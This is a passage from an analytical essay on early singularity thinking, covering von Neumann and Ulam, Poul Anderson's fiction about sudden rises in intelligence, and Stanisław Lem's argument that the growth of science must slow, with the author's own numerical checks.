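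He thought the next few decades might make energy free, "just like the unmetered air", but he paid more attention to the climate. He wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. If the dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of three, it might have cooled the world by six degrees. The last Ice Age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. People could deliberately warm a region by spreading a very thin layer of dark material over its ice. He compared the cost to that of building railways or another major industry, and thought such intervention would probably come within a few decades. Because a measure in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries, intervention would tie nations together more tightly than the threat of nuclear war had.

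Von Neumann gave several reasons why people could not simply stop technological progress. The parts of science and technology depend on one another so closely that in the long run only a ban on all progress would work. Useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that even military secrecy separates them for only perhaps five years. A ban would have to cover the whole world, and an authority able to enforce it would already have solved the international problem that made the ban necessary. He also thought that industrial civilisation would not accept a ban unless the disasters had already happened. He concluded that "for progress there is no cure" and recommended a long series of small, correct decisions.

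Some of his forecasts have held up better than others. The superpowers reached 1980 without a nuclear war, and energy is still not free. Warming from carbon dioxide has turned out to matter far more than deliberate control of the climate.

### Technology, war or thinking machines

Von Neumann's essay and Ulam's sentence both begin with accelerating technology and changing ways of life, and in both the old arrangements can't go on. Von Neumann also wrote that nobody could say what would follow the crisis. He added that past experience showed that even smaller technological changes had transformed politics and society in ways nobody could predict, and that most first guesses were wrong. This is a kind of prediction horizon, but he attributed it to the complexity of human society, not to minds greater than ours.

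If the conversation took place in the mid-1950s, this crisis was probably its subject. But the essay doesn't use the word "singularity", and its ending is milder than Ulam's sentence. Von Neumann thought that the human species had passed similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through, "after varying amounts of trouble". Ulam's phrase "as we know them" is compatible with survival, since human affairs could continue in a form that people of the 1950s would not have recognised.

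If the conversation took place earlier, its subject was more likely nuclear energy in the broader sense than war. After 1945 von Neumann expected a catastrophic war almost at once, and he would hardly have described that as an ever faster change in the way people live. Ulam reports on page 39 that von Neumann expected nuclear energy to change society, and science in particular, more profoundly than any technological discovery "in the previous history of the race". The sentence about the singularity ends a phrase with almost the same words. As a very young man, von Neumann had already believed that nuclear energy would change the order of human activities in his lifetime. On page 30 Ulam describes von Neumann's hopes of controlling the climate and borrows a phrase from the *Fortune* essay, "the great globe itself".

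The evidence that the sentence refers to thinking machines is much weaker. Ulam ranked the theory of automata among von Neumann's most fertile ideas, but on page 35 he expected it only to help mathematics describe, in an extremely simplified way, how an organism and its nervous system work. He didn't suggest that machines might surpass people except at arithmetic, where he noted elsewhere that they were already many thousands of times faster. He could easily have mentioned the complexity threshold next to the singularity if he had thought the two were connected.

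Von Neumann also had the material for such a forecast. In another article from his time on the Atomic Energy Commission, "Defense in Atomic War", he estimated that computing capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which comes to a thousandfold in ten years. He used the figure to illustrate how quickly weapons research was growing more complex. In the *Fortune* essay he called progress in automatic control "explosive", the word he had used in 1949 for machines that build more complicated machines. This time he meant improvements in passing information around an organisation or a mechanism, and he expected computers to run factories and help with economic planning. The two friends may have talked about machines surpassing people, but nothing Ulam wrote in 1958 shows that they did.

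One remembered conversation is also weak evidence for what von Neumann believed. He once told Ulam that a calculation for the hydrogen bomb would probably take more arithmetical steps than humanity had ever performed. They then noticed that the world's schoolchildren do more multiplications than that in a few years. In January 1974, Ulam told the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota that von Neumann "tended to tell people what they wanted to hear" (*Ulam and Rota discuss von Neumann*).

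### Ulam's later recollections

In the same talk Ulam said that von Neumann's most important work was on automata, the brain, computing and hydrodynamics. He regretted that von Neumann had not lived to see how computers had "revolutionised everything", and he expected them to influence science in general and even pure mathematics. He did not bring up the singularity here, although he had seen sixteen more years of progress.

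Ulam's memoir, *Adventures of a Mathematician*, followed in 1976. Stafforini's *Adventures of a mathematician* quotes a passage in which Ulam says he once planned a book on von Neumann's scientific life. Ulam writes that it never ceased to surprise him that a few scribbles on a blackboard could "change the course of human affairs". He had also used the phrase "human affairs" in 1958, but here he describes them as changing course and continuing.

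*Stanislaw Ulam*, a page of teaching notes, quotes another passage from the memoir, about the growth of science. During a talk at Princeton for the twenty-fifth anniversary of von Neumann's computer, Ulam began to estimate in his head how many theorems mathematicians publish each year. Von Neumann had already complained in one of his last articles that no one could have more than a passing knowledge of a third of pure mathematics. In 1974 Ulam recalled that he had once, at von Neumann's suggestion, made up a doctoral examination that von Neumann could not pass. It had questions in differential geometry, number theory, algebra and a couple of other fields, and von Neumann agreed that he could not have answered any of them.

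## Poul Anderson's stories of raised intelligence, 1948 to 1962

Ulam described a break that seemed to be coming but didn't say what would cause it. Anderson had to give a cause in each of his stories. In "Genius" (1948), an empire selects clever people and settles them together. In *Brain Wave* (1954), every brain on Earth improves at once, and in "Kings Who Die" (1962), a human brain is connected directly to a computer. All three stories start with living brains, whereas Campbell's Machine improved itself without one.

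### A planet of selected people

"Genius" appeared in *Astounding* in December 1948, when Anderson was 22. A galactic empire has settled very intelligent people on a planet and secretly observes their descendants. The people in charge disagree about whether to continue the experiment or destroy the colony before it becomes dangerous.

Animal breeders predict the effect of such selection with the formula R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the share of that advantage their children inherit, and R is how far the children exceed the average. If the founders have an IQ of 160 and the share is one half, their children will average 130. Without further selection, the average stays near 130 in later generations. With the usual spread of scores, about one in 44 colonists would then have an IQ of 160 or above, compared with one in 32,000 of everyone else.

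The colony's advantage over the empire is still smaller than it sounds, because an empire of a trillion people would have about 32 million at that level anyway. The colony's advantage is concentration, which Ulam also thought remarkable about Princeton in the 1930s.

The overseers can't rule out a hidden plot by watching the colony, because a well-hidden plot looks the same as a harmless colony. Suppose they begin by giving the colony a 70 percent chance of being harmless, a 20 percent chance of being openly dangerous, and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and clever enough to hide it. After a century without trouble, they can rule out open danger, and the total risk falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. More watching won't lower it further. All of the remaining risk is that of a hidden plot, which has risen from 10 percent to 12.5 percent.

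Containing the colony is at first easier than judging it. A fleet can destroy a planet without understanding anyone on it, but only until the colonists build ships or find allies. By waiting, the overseers therefore lose some control, and after a while they learn nothing new. The empire could recruit overseers from its own 32 million geniuses, but someone would then have to judge those recruits.

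### *Brain Wave*: the cause and the size of the jump

*Space Science Fiction* printed the first part of the novel under another title in September 1953, according to Author Wars' *The Escape (Part 1 of 2)*. The magazine closed before printing the rest, and Ballantine published the whole book in June 1954. The critic Mark R. Kelly goes through it chapter by chapter in Black Gate's *Humanity Uplifted*.

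In the novel, Earth has spent millions of years inside a vast field in space that inhibited "certain electromagnetic and electrochemical processes" (quoted in Johnson, *Think fast*). When the planet leaves the field, nerve cells work faster, and within a day people and animals are cleverer. At a scientific institute in New York, the physicist Peter Corinth and his colleagues notice that some instruments give slightly different readings from the day before, and they work out the cause from this difference.

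Glenn (2016) writes in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (35)* that everyone in the novel becomes five times more intelligent. This is hard to interpret as a measurement, because a modern IQ score expresses a person's rank among other people, with 15 points to one standard deviation. A score of 500, five times the average, would put someone far above every human who has ever lived, but it wouldn't tell us what they could do. Corinth's neighbour Felix Mandelbaum, a union official, makes a related complaint in the novel when he says that a Kalahari bushman would laugh at an intelligence test that left out the ability to find water.

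Anderson's animals must be thinking better as well as faster. "Five times" would have a clear meaning if it referred only to speed. A year's thinking would take 73 days, but nobody would reach a conclusion they couldn't have reached before with enough patience. The first chapter, however, opens with a rabbit getting out of a trap. Ten hours in a trap at five times the normal speed would give a rabbit the equivalent of 50 hours to think, and ordinary rabbits don't work out how to open traps in two days.

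Multiplication also widens the gaps between people. If scores of 70, 100 and 150 all rise fivefold, to 350, 500 and 750, everyone keeps the same rank, but the gap between the lowest and the highest grows from 80 points to 400. Archie Brock, a farmhand who has always thought himself a bit dim, suddenly grasps how far away the stars are, but he is still less able than nearly everyone around him.

### Work, speech and government

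The change first shows in people's work. On the first day, Corinth has an insight into a technical problem, Mandelbaum thinks of a way to reorganise his union, and the elevator operator wonders about taking a course. On the farm where Brock works, a horse deliberately breaks the plough. In the following weeks, people with dull jobs refuse to keep doing them, and many riot or leave the city.

One of the most convincing ideas in the book is that a fivefold rise in intelligence can lower production for a while. There are no more workers than before, and someone who thinks five times as fast still unloads a truck at the old speed. Cleverer people could in time design machines for the dull jobs, but a city needs food every day until then. This effect is easy to miss if one thinks of intelligence only as a source of inventions.

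Speech changes at about the same stage. The scientists at the institute begin to talk in clipped phrases and leave the rest to context.

Government takes longer to settle into a new form, although newspapers report a state of emergency in a communist country almost at once. Two months after the change, most shops in the town near the farm have closed, and a man at the grocery store tells Brock that people hardly need formal government any more. New York still needs it, and Mandelbaum becomes a fixer for the city and then its chief administrator. Facing a revolt, the Soviet government fires nuclear missiles at the United States as a last resort, and a force field on top of the Empire State Building stops four of them.

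Kelly's summary, that society crumbles because people no longer need it, fits the later chapters badly. The new authorities have undercover "Observers" who report missing supplies, and an armed starship that they use against their opponents. Very clever people may be able to run a small town without officials, but apparently not a world with nuclear weapons.

Anderson considered what higher intelligence would not change. "Basic personality does not change", one character remarks. Millions of people who never had an original thought gain powerful brains but keep their old prejudices, and they use most of their new power for "elaborate rationalization" of them. Many follow a man who calls himself the Third Ba'al. If this is right, a reader from before the change can still predict a good deal about people after it. They will be frightened, quarrel over religion and look for someone to follow,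 even if nobody can guess what they will invent. The bold version of Vinge's school rejects this distinction, since it holds that nothing after the change can be predicted.

Mandelbaum comes close to that view near the end, when he says that humanity can now go somewhere, "nobody knows where, nobody can even guess". But he is one of the cleverer people himself, and he finds the future hard to predict because the people who will make it are as clever as he is.

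### Those who are left behind

Brock stays on the farm, where other people who don't fit in gradually join him. He turns down an invitation to move to the town. When he has to slaughter a sheep, he wonders what the rest of the flock will understand if they see it. He reflects that the animals have lost the harmony of a life run by instinct and have no language to express what is wrong.

Corinth's wife Sheila has the opposite difficulty. On the first morning she picks up Conrad's *Lord Jim* instead of a mystery novel, but she can't bear what her mind has become, and she breaks down. She connects herself to the electroshock equipment in her husband's laboratory, which damages her brain and leaves her happy, with an IQ of about 150. Before the change, about one person in 2,300 scored that high, but the new society plans to send her to a "moron colony". She ends up on Brock's farm. Most of the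 more intelligent people intend to leave Earth, and Corinth's colleague Nathan Lewis tells Brock that people like Brock will inherit it.

Critics disagree about whether Anderson approved of the rise in intelligence. Kelly takes the novel as a defence of progress and contrasts it with thrillers in which scientific advance is a danger the heroes must defeat. Fantasy Literature finds that civilisation changes drastically and "mostly not in positive ways". The plot supports both readings, because Anderson lets the change stand and gives its defenders the last word, but also spends much of the book on people it has hurt.

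### The plan to reverse the change

The climax is an argument about whether to undo the jump in intelligence. On a Pacific atoll, a small international group prepares to launch a generator that will surround Earth with an inhibiting field again. Mandelbaum and Corinth arrive in a starship and destroy the launch vessel. One conspirator, a French philosopher, says that the change has turned man into "a calculating machine" and given him nothing to replace his art or the small pleasures after a day's work. Mandelbaum answers that people can build a new culture, and that it is megalomania for a few to decide for everyone.

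This last point is less decisive than it sounds, because nobody agreed to the original change either. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published a thought experiment that tests the conspirators' position better. A chemical in the water supply is going to lower everyone's intelligence, so people use gene therapy to raise it permanently by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Most people would find it absurd to put the chemical back, but someone who thinks the old level was best has to explain why they shouldn't.

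Anderson's plot has the same structure if one assumes that life on Earth evolved better brains to make up for the field. The conspirators can reply that the transition harms people like Sheila, but putting the field back would impose a second transition on everybody. The novel never seriously considers a safe and voluntary version of what Sheila does to herself, which might have satisfied both sides.

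### A break without a loop

The jump in intelligence has a single cause outside human control. People then develop technology very quickly, including the force shield and a faster-than-light ship. A self-improvement loop would also require some of that technology to raise intelligence, but the two devices in the novel that change intelligence, the inhibiting field and the electroshock machine, both lower it. As with von Neumann's machine that builds a copy of itself plus one extra device, the increase happens once and does not lead to another.

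*Brain Wave* therefore describes the kind of break in history that Vinge's school has in mind, but with a different cause from the one Good's school proposes. The break also does not result from accelerating growth, since nothing in the preceding years signals it.

Corinth and Lewis take the first starship out and accidentally re-enter the field. Their intelligence fades until they manage to turn the ship around. They then survey 19 Earth-like planets and find intelligent life on 14 of them, none of it more advanced than humanity was before the change.

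A possible reason, given the premise, is that natural selection favours better brains only until a species has mastered its surroundings. The other species reached that level and stopped. Life on Earth had to reach it while the field held every brain back, so it evolved brains that were far better than necessary once the field was gone. Glenn says the field had covered Earth since the Cretaceous, which would have given evolution plenty of time to compensate.

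If that is the explanation, intelligence has no natural tendency to keep rising, and an intelligence explosion is unlikely in Anderson's universe. But the survey is weaker evidence than it looks. If a fifth of all intelligent species surpassed the human level, a random sample of 14 would still miss them all about 4 percent of the time. A more serious problem is that very advanced species may leave their planets. At the end of the novel the most intelligent humans prepare to leave Earth, and a visitor who arrived a century later might meet only people like Brock and conclude that human intelligence had stopped rising too.

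### "Kings Who Die" and the human half of the pair

Anderson's "Kings Who Die" is a war story built around a direct link between a human brain and a computer, and Vinge cites it in his 1993 essay. It was the cover story of *If* in March 1962, and the magazine's average paid circulation for the previous year was 56,000, according to Author Wars' *If, March 1962*. Judith Merril reprinted the story in her yearly anthology in 1963, and Anderson included it in his collection *Seven Conquests* in 1969, according to Author Wars' *Kings Who Die*.

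The idea was unusual for its time. Ascher surveyed computers in fiction in December 1962 and found that most stories treated them as tools and held their owners responsible. One such story is Anderson's "Sam Hall" (1953), in which a computer helps to run a dictatorship. Its chief programmer starts a revolution by entering false records that blame every act of rebellion on a man who doesn't exist. The computer treats whatever people enter as true, so the person who understands it best has power over everyone who relies on it.

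The closest thing to a brain linked to a computer in Ascher's survey is "The 64-Square Madhouse", in which a computer plays in a chess tournament and its programmer adjusts it between games to suit the next opponent. The story calls this "a man-made symbiotic partnership". But the programmer can contribute only once per game, while a direct link would let brain and computer work together on every move. None of the stories Ascher summarises has a computer that designs a better computer. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an artificial brain builds 300-foot giants that have no brains, an example of the decline in complexity that von Neumann wanted to explain.

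The gain from pairing a human with a computer depends on how much of the work the human still does. "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a 1960 paper by the American psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, proposed that people should set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. Licklider had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, such as looking things up or plotting graphs. If a computer takes over that 85 percent and the human does the remaining 15 percent at the old speed, the pair can work at most about 6.7 times as fast as the human alone.

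| Speed of the computer's share | Speed of the pair |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 6.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 6.6 times |
| Unlimited | 6.7 times |

More than half of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold improvement, and even an infinitely fast computer makes the pair less than seven times as fast as Licklider alone. These figures cover only speed, and the pair might also have ideas that neither would have had separately.

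Linking a brain to a computer raises intelligence, but an intelligence explosion would also require the pair to design a better computer or a better link, and the next pair to do the same. Better computers alone would not keep the process going because, as the table shows, each new computer adds less than the one before as long as the human share stays the same. The process could continue only if the link also sped up the human or moved more and more of the judging and goal-setting to the machine, and in the second case the human would eventually have little left to do.

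Anderson returned to the combination of human and machine minds in his novel *Genesis* (2000). It is set in the far future, when machine intelligences have spread through the galaxy and one of them, Gaia, looks after Earth.

### How to write a mind cleverer than one's own

It is hard to write dialogue for characters more intelligent than oneself, because the writer has to think of the clever things they say. In *Brain Wave*, Anderson deals with this partly through clipped speech, in which the scientists say a few words and their colleagues understand the rest.

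Clipped speech has some basis in information theory. In 1951 the American mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter of a text. With enough context, each letter carried about one bit of information, compared with 4.7 bits for a letter chosen at random from 26. In principle, a message of 100 letters could shrink to about 21 without losing anything, provided the listener could predict as well as the speaker. Cleverer people might predict better and need fewer letters. Anderson can therefore make two characters look clever in a single clipped exchange without inventing a brilliant idea for either of them.

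But people who know each other well, such as surgeons or married couples, also talk this way because they share a context. Brevity alone doesn't show that the characters are intelligent, so the reader has to take the author's word for it. Clipped speech is also easier to misunderstand, because most of the redundancy in ordinary language protects against mishearing.

Authors have other advantages over their characters. They can spend a week on what a character thinks of in a second, and they can start from the answer. A writer can multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, then have a character factor 8,633 at a glance. Detective writers do the same when they plant clues to a murder whose solution they already know.

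This works for any problem that is easier to set than to solve, but not for open questions, because an author who could write out the correct theory of faster-than-light travel would have discovered it. Anderson can only report that the starship flies. Telling the story from Brock's point of view helps, since he doesn't understand the new science either and has no reason to explain it.

The method fails in the debate on the atoll. Kelly is right that Anderson does justice to both sides, but the debaters are supposed to be some of the most intelligent people who have ever lived, and they argue about God and progress in terms any reader of 1954 could follow. Anderson's claim that personality doesn't change, which is plausible but also very convenient for a novelist, makes this easier to accept.

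### What a story can establish

A story can show that a set of assumptions is consistent, somewhat as a mathematician proves that axioms are consistent by describing one object that satisfies them all. That is enough to refute a claim that something must be so. *Brain Wave*, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that only self-improving machines could cause a break in the history of intelligence. A story's proof is less rigorous than a mathematical one, because a novel leaves most of its world undescribed and the undescribed parts may contain a contradiction.

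Consistency is very weak evidence that a story is likely, and vivid detail can mislead. If a plot needs ten independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance, the whole plot has about an 11 percent chance, but each added step may make the story more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this effect even among professional forecasters. In 1982 they asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and put it more than three times as high, although a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

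Nobody has found a field in space that slows down nerve cells, so *Brain Wave* has almost no value as a forecast. But its account of what happens after intelligence rises doesn't depend on the field. If something else raised intelligence just as suddenly, cities would still need truck drivers, and many drivers would begin to question why they should do the job.

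## Lem on why the growth of science must slow, 1964

Anderson invented a field in space to cause the break in history in his novel, but Lem looked for a cause in the statistics of science. In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem (1964) argued that science had grown exponentially for three hundred years, that it would soon run out of people, and that civilisation would then have to find another way of acquiring knowledge. His forecast starts from the reasons why growth must slow, whereas most forecasts of a singularity assume that growth will continue.

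The title is a pastiche of Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*. The book covers evolution, life elsewhere in the universe, cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms) and what is now called virtual reality. Lem wrote it in 1963, according to his official site, Lem.pl. The site compares the book to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author doesn't expect every climber to reach every peak. In a statement reprinted in FoAM's *Summa Technologiae*, Lem says he wrote about what could happen, not what would.

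Lem is less modest about his argument on science. He opens the fourth chapter (page 77) by calling its contents predictions from "well-known and thoroughly researched facts". On page 85 he admits that the remedies he is about to describe are pure fiction, but says that the slowdown in the growth of science is not. It is therefore fair to check the slowdown like any other forecast.

These page numbers are from Joanna Zylinska's English translation (University of Minnesota Press, 2013), which follows the Polish edition of 1974. Lem revised the text for that edition and for the second, *Summa technologiae* (1967), which a library record describes as expanded. The conclusion is dated August 1966. Any sentence in the English version may therefore have been written up to ten years after the first edition, so showing that Lem had an idea before Good published in 1965 requires checking the Polish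 text of 1964. The growth argument probably dates from the first edition, since its main source had been in print since 1961.

### Price's piles of journals

That source was *Science Since Babylon* by Derek de Solla Price, a British historian of science who taught at Yale. In the late 1940s Price taught mathematics in Singapore, and he kept the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in his bedroom while the college built a library. According to Discover's *The Science of Science*, he piled up the volumes by decade, starting from 1665, and saw that the height of the piles rose exponentially. He later found the same pattern in the papers of a single field between 1760 and 1880.

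In the book, which grew out of lectures he gave in 1959 (The Portal Wiki, *Science Since Babylon*), he turned this into a law. Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013) summarises it as the number of journals doubling every fifteen years and growing tenfold every half-century. The two rates agree, because fifty years contain three and a third doublings, which multiply the number by 10.1.

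The science-fiction writer Marek Oramus says in an interview with Culture.pl that Lem could get almost no Western material when he wrote *Summa*, and so had to think everything up himself. But this chapter's first note (page 375) names Price's book, and the text uses Price's doubling time for journals, so Oramus's claim is too strong for this chapter unless Lem added the note later.

Lem attributes the growth to the fact that every discovery leads to others, so their "births" are proportional to the number already made (page 79). Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, quantified a similar mechanism. The average paper attracts one citation a year, and it takes about twelve citations to make a new paper, so the literature grows by roughly a twelfth, or 8 percent, each year. Each paper becomes less useful at about the same rate as the literature grows, so the number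 of citations it receives each year stays almost constant.

Price is also the source of the often-repeated figure, given in Decoding the Heavens' *The father of scientometrics* (2010), that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. If the number of scientists doubles every fifteen years and a scientist lives for 45 years after entering the profession, seven eighths of all scientists up to any given date are alive on that date. The figure would therefore have been just as true in 1850, so it is not a sign that the present is special.

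### Why the curve has to bend

Lem writes that science and technology have reinforced each other since the Industrial Revolution (page 78). Scientists pass their discoveries to engineers, and when a discovery succeeds, the research behind it gets more support. When engineers show no interest, the theoretical research continues anyway, so the feedback mostly increases research.

Exponential growth in nature doesn't last. A bacterial colony that kept doubling would soon turn the whole mass of the Earth into bacteria, but its surroundings stop it first. Lem thought science would run short of people. At the pace of the time, he wrote, every inhabitant of the Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years, and after that each person would have to be several scientists at once (page 79). The growth of science would therefore have to follow an S-shaped curve, and he expected the bend thirty to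 seventy years ahead (page 85), or between about 1994 and 2034.

Lem believed he could already see the slowdown beginning. Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895 drew a considerable share of the world's physicists, whereas equally important discoveries in Lem's day drew a fraction of one percent, because there were so many other things to study. This is weaker evidence than he thought. If the number of physicists doubled every ten years for seventy years, it grew 128-fold, and a tenth of the profession in 1895 would be as many people as 0.08 percent of it in 1965.

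The shortage would not affect technology immediately, because theory is always ahead of industry, and Lem estimated that the unused results would last about another hundred years. After that he expected a "developmental crisis". He estimated that technology was improving by 6 percent a year and pointed out that the needs of much of humanity were still unmet. With the population growing by 2 percent a year, technology has to improve by more than 2 percent for the average person to gain anything, so a slowdown could easily become a decline.

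Governments or scientists would also have to choose which research to drop. Lem thinks they would often choose wrongly, because useful technology usually comes from research with no practical goal. He compares science to a lottery with a million tickets, a thousand of which win. A group that buys every ticket gets all the prizes, but one that buys only half may get none (page 80).

The arithmetic in this comparison is badly off. Someone who buys half the tickets at random can expect 500 prizes, and the chance of winning nothing is below one in 10^300. The comparison works only if the prizes come in clusters. Suppose research has ten fields, all the prizes lie in three of them, and a civilisation can pursue only five, chosen at random. It then has a one in twelve chance of missing all three. If all the prizes lie in one field, it misses them half the time. Lem's worry is reasonable if whole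 fields are either barren or rich, but much less so if discoveries are spread evenly.

### Lem's figures checked

Lem's forecast for the number of scientific journals doesn't fit the growth rule he used. He gave the current number as about 100,000 and expected a million by 2000 (page 79). Under the rule, a tenfold rise takes fifty years, so the 100,000 must be the figure for 1950. If the count starts from 100,000 in 1964, the rule gives only about 530,000 by 2000. Price had put the number at about 10,000 in 1900, and Lem's figures look like the next steps in a series that multiplies by ten every fifty years.

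The starting figure is also too high for the number of journals anyone could have subscribed to, because Price's curve counted every journal ever founded. In a 1965 paper he used 30,000 as an example of the number still publishing, and wrote that most journals with only one or two issues never publish another. He also split a growth rate of 7 percent a year into 17 percent founded and 10 percent closed. At those rates, the number ever founded is 17/7, or about 2.4, times the number still publishing. If 30,000 were still publishing, about 73,000 would have been founded, which explains much of the difference.

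Lem's claim about everyone becoming a scientist is further off. He says the number of scientists doubles every ten years (page 84), which makes a 32-fold increase in fifty years. For everyone to be a scientist by then, one person in 32, or about 100 million people, would have had to be one in 1964. The *UNESCO Science Report* of 2021 counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, or one person in 860.

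The bend can come much earlier than that, since science competes with other professions for people and money long before it employs everybody. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, notes that Price knew the growth could not last. Price thought the bend had begun around 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries. He expected "virtual breakdown" 30 to 45 years later, because growth takes about three doubling times to go from free to saturated, whatever the ceiling. An S-shaped curve takes about that long (3.2 doubling times) to rise from a tenth of its ceiling to half. The growth rate has then fallen by only about half, so "breakdown" overstates the change.

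Price also thought that developing countries could keep world science doubling at its usual rate while the leading countries stalled, until no great country had close to a majority of scientific work. China has since overtaken the United States in the number of papers. Lem treats the planet as a single unit and does not consider such shifts between countries.

Lem says that discoveries double only every thirty years (page 84).

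| Year | Scientists | Discoveries a year | Discoveries per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 60 | 64 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 90 | 512 | 8 | 1/64 |

Lem's figures imply that the yield per scientist halves every fifteen years, though he doesn't say so. His only source for the thirty-year figure is the dusty dissertations in university archives, none of which, he says, has led to a useful result. A review of Price in The New York Review of Books gives milder figures, with science as a whole doubling every ten or fifteen years and very good work every twenty. The yield per scientist still falls either way, halving every twenty years if the number of scientists doubles every ten, and every sixty if it doubles every fifteen.

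Price's paper suggests where the twenty years might come from. He estimated that roughly the square root of the number of authors produce half the literature, so a thousand out of a million scientists write half of it. If the number of scientists doubles every ten years, its square root doubles every twenty. Lem's thirty years would mean that discoveries grow with the cube root of the number of scientists, so doubling the discoveries would take eight times as many scientists.

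Lem doesn't discuss why the yield was falling, but what happens after the bend depends on the reason. The table shows three explanations that fit his two doubling times equally well, and what each implies if the number of scientists suddenly stops growing.

| Why the yield fell | Discoveries a year after the bend | Total discoveries after the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding, as more scientists chase the same results | Constant | Double in 43 years |
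| Depletion, as the easy discoveries go first | Down to a quarter after a century | Double in a century |
| A decline that continues whatever the number of scientists | Down to a quarter in 30 years | Never exceed 1.5 times the present total |

Only the last of these looks like a crisis within a lifetime.

### Science as a channel

Lem's term "information barrier" comes from communication theory, in which a channel can carry only so much information in a given time. He treats science as the channel that connects a civilisation with the world, and each scientist as a strand of it (page 83). New scientists widen the channel, but they also produce more information, which takes still more scientists to handle. Once there are no more recruits, science "cannot absorb the avalanche of information" coming towards it. He also calls this the "megabyte bomb".

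Lem argues that the growth of science matters for a practical reason: a civilisation can move from one source of energy to the next only if it learns how in time, and each move has taken more energy than the last. If coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, he says, people would hardly have managed to build nuclear reactors in the middle of the twentieth (page 82).

Since nobody knows where the next discovery will come from, scientists have to "research whatever we can" (page 84). Lem pictures them as a line of people walking into a space that keeps widening. As long as newcomers keep joining, the distance between neighbours stays the same. When they stop coming, the line stretches and misses things it would otherwise have found.

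Lem uses "information" in two senses. The first is what scientists write. If each scientist writes at a constant rate, the avalanche stops accelerating once the number of scientists stops growing. The second is what remains to be investigated. Lem says later that new disciplines keep branching off after the number of scientists has levelled off (page 88), so the work could grow faster than any fixed number of scientists could handle. His argument for a barrier depends on the second sense, but the figures for journals measure the first.

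The capacity of each strand isn't fixed either. A scientist with a search engine and a computer can find and process far more information than one with a card index. Lem knew this, and the book uses the word "ariadnology" for the theory of finding one's way through stored knowledge.

On pages 79 to 84, Lem argues that science will run out of people, and he hardly mentions the limits of a single brain. Lee Billings's essay *The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014), which did much to introduce Lem to readers interested in the singularity, instead describes the barrier as a point where human brains can no longer cope with the deluge of information. Billings also says that without a major intervention civilisation would collapse into a crisis from which it might never fully recover. Lem wrote that he was not predicting the fall of civilisation (page 81). He expected science to stop growing without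 limit but to survive in another form.

### A win, a draw or a defeat

Lem describes what comes next as a game between Civilisation and Nature (pages 85 to 89). He acknowledges that his three outcomes don't cover every possibility.

To win, a civilisation has to build channels with whatever capacity it needs. It might do so with intelligence amplifiers, machines that at first help scientists and soon surpass them. Or it might "extract" information from nature directly, without any brain, human or electronic. Lem's model for this is heredity, because evolution has accumulated an enormous amount of working knowledge in the genes of organisms without anyone thinking about it. He believed that only this second method would be a full victory.

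In a draw, the civilisation stops trying to keep up with nature and isolates itself. It already has energy for millions of years, and it uses cybernetics to build "a world within a world", an artificial reality that produces its own information and filters out the excess from outside. It can go on developing there, but an observer in space would see nothing of it. The idea also appealed to Lem because astronomers had found no trace of the giant engineering works one might expect from very old civilisations. In a note to the previous chapter, he picks isolation as the most probable explanation (page 373).

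It's less clear that a civilisation could afford to stop studying nature. Its walls and power supply would still be part of the physical universe, and sooner or later something would threaten them in a way nobody had foreseen. A draw therefore probably requires much of the science it was supposed to make unnecessary.

A defeated civilisation gives up one field of research after another until it studies only a few. One that is short of energy will concentrate on energy, and another may find that astronomy has become a luxury. Lem calls this "speciation", by analogy with the origin of species. He raises the objection that the sciences depend on each other, so neglecting physics will soon harm chemistry and medicine as well (page 88). He replies that speciation could still happen, but that it would leave the civilisation crippled. It might withstand disturbances in its star but not an epidemic,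 or have no memory because it had stopped studying history.

Lem thought the arms race had already made his civilisation overspecialised, and he compared its weapons to the jaws and armour of Mesozoic reptiles. Unlike a reptile, a civilisation can reverse its specialisation, but doing so gets harder the longer it waits. Individuals also lose freedom, since the state may have to limit births or decide who enters which profession. Even so, Lem thought centuries of rises and falls were more likely than a single collapse.

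### An army of artificial scientists

Lem did not think a shortage of scientists could be solved by building machines to do the same work, as some laboratories now try to do with AI. He argued briefly that the machines would leave the structure of science unchanged and that their number could not grow forever either, so "we can defer a crisis but not overcome it" (page 86).

Lem is right that there is a limit, but artificial scientists could defer it by a century or two, which is long compared with the thirty to seventy years he gave the old system. Suppose that each artificial scientist uses one kilowatt. Humanity's present energy use of about 20 terawatts could run 20 billion of them, some 2,000 times the number of human researchers in 2018. If the number of researchers doubled every ten years from its 2018 level, it would reach 20 billion in about 110 years. All the sunlight that reaches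 the Earth could run 174 trillion, a number that would take about 240 years to reach. If the number doubled every year instead, it would take only 24 years to reach 174 trillion.

How much the army helps again depends on why the yield per scientist falls. If the cause is crowding, a thousand times as many scientists make only ten times as many discoveries a year. If the cause is depletion, the army helps much more at first. A workforce of constant size would need about 14,400 years to multiply the total number of discoveries by ten, while one a thousand times as large would need a little over 14. But by then the easy discoveries are gone, and the total is growing at 2.3 percent a year, the same rate as before the army arrived.

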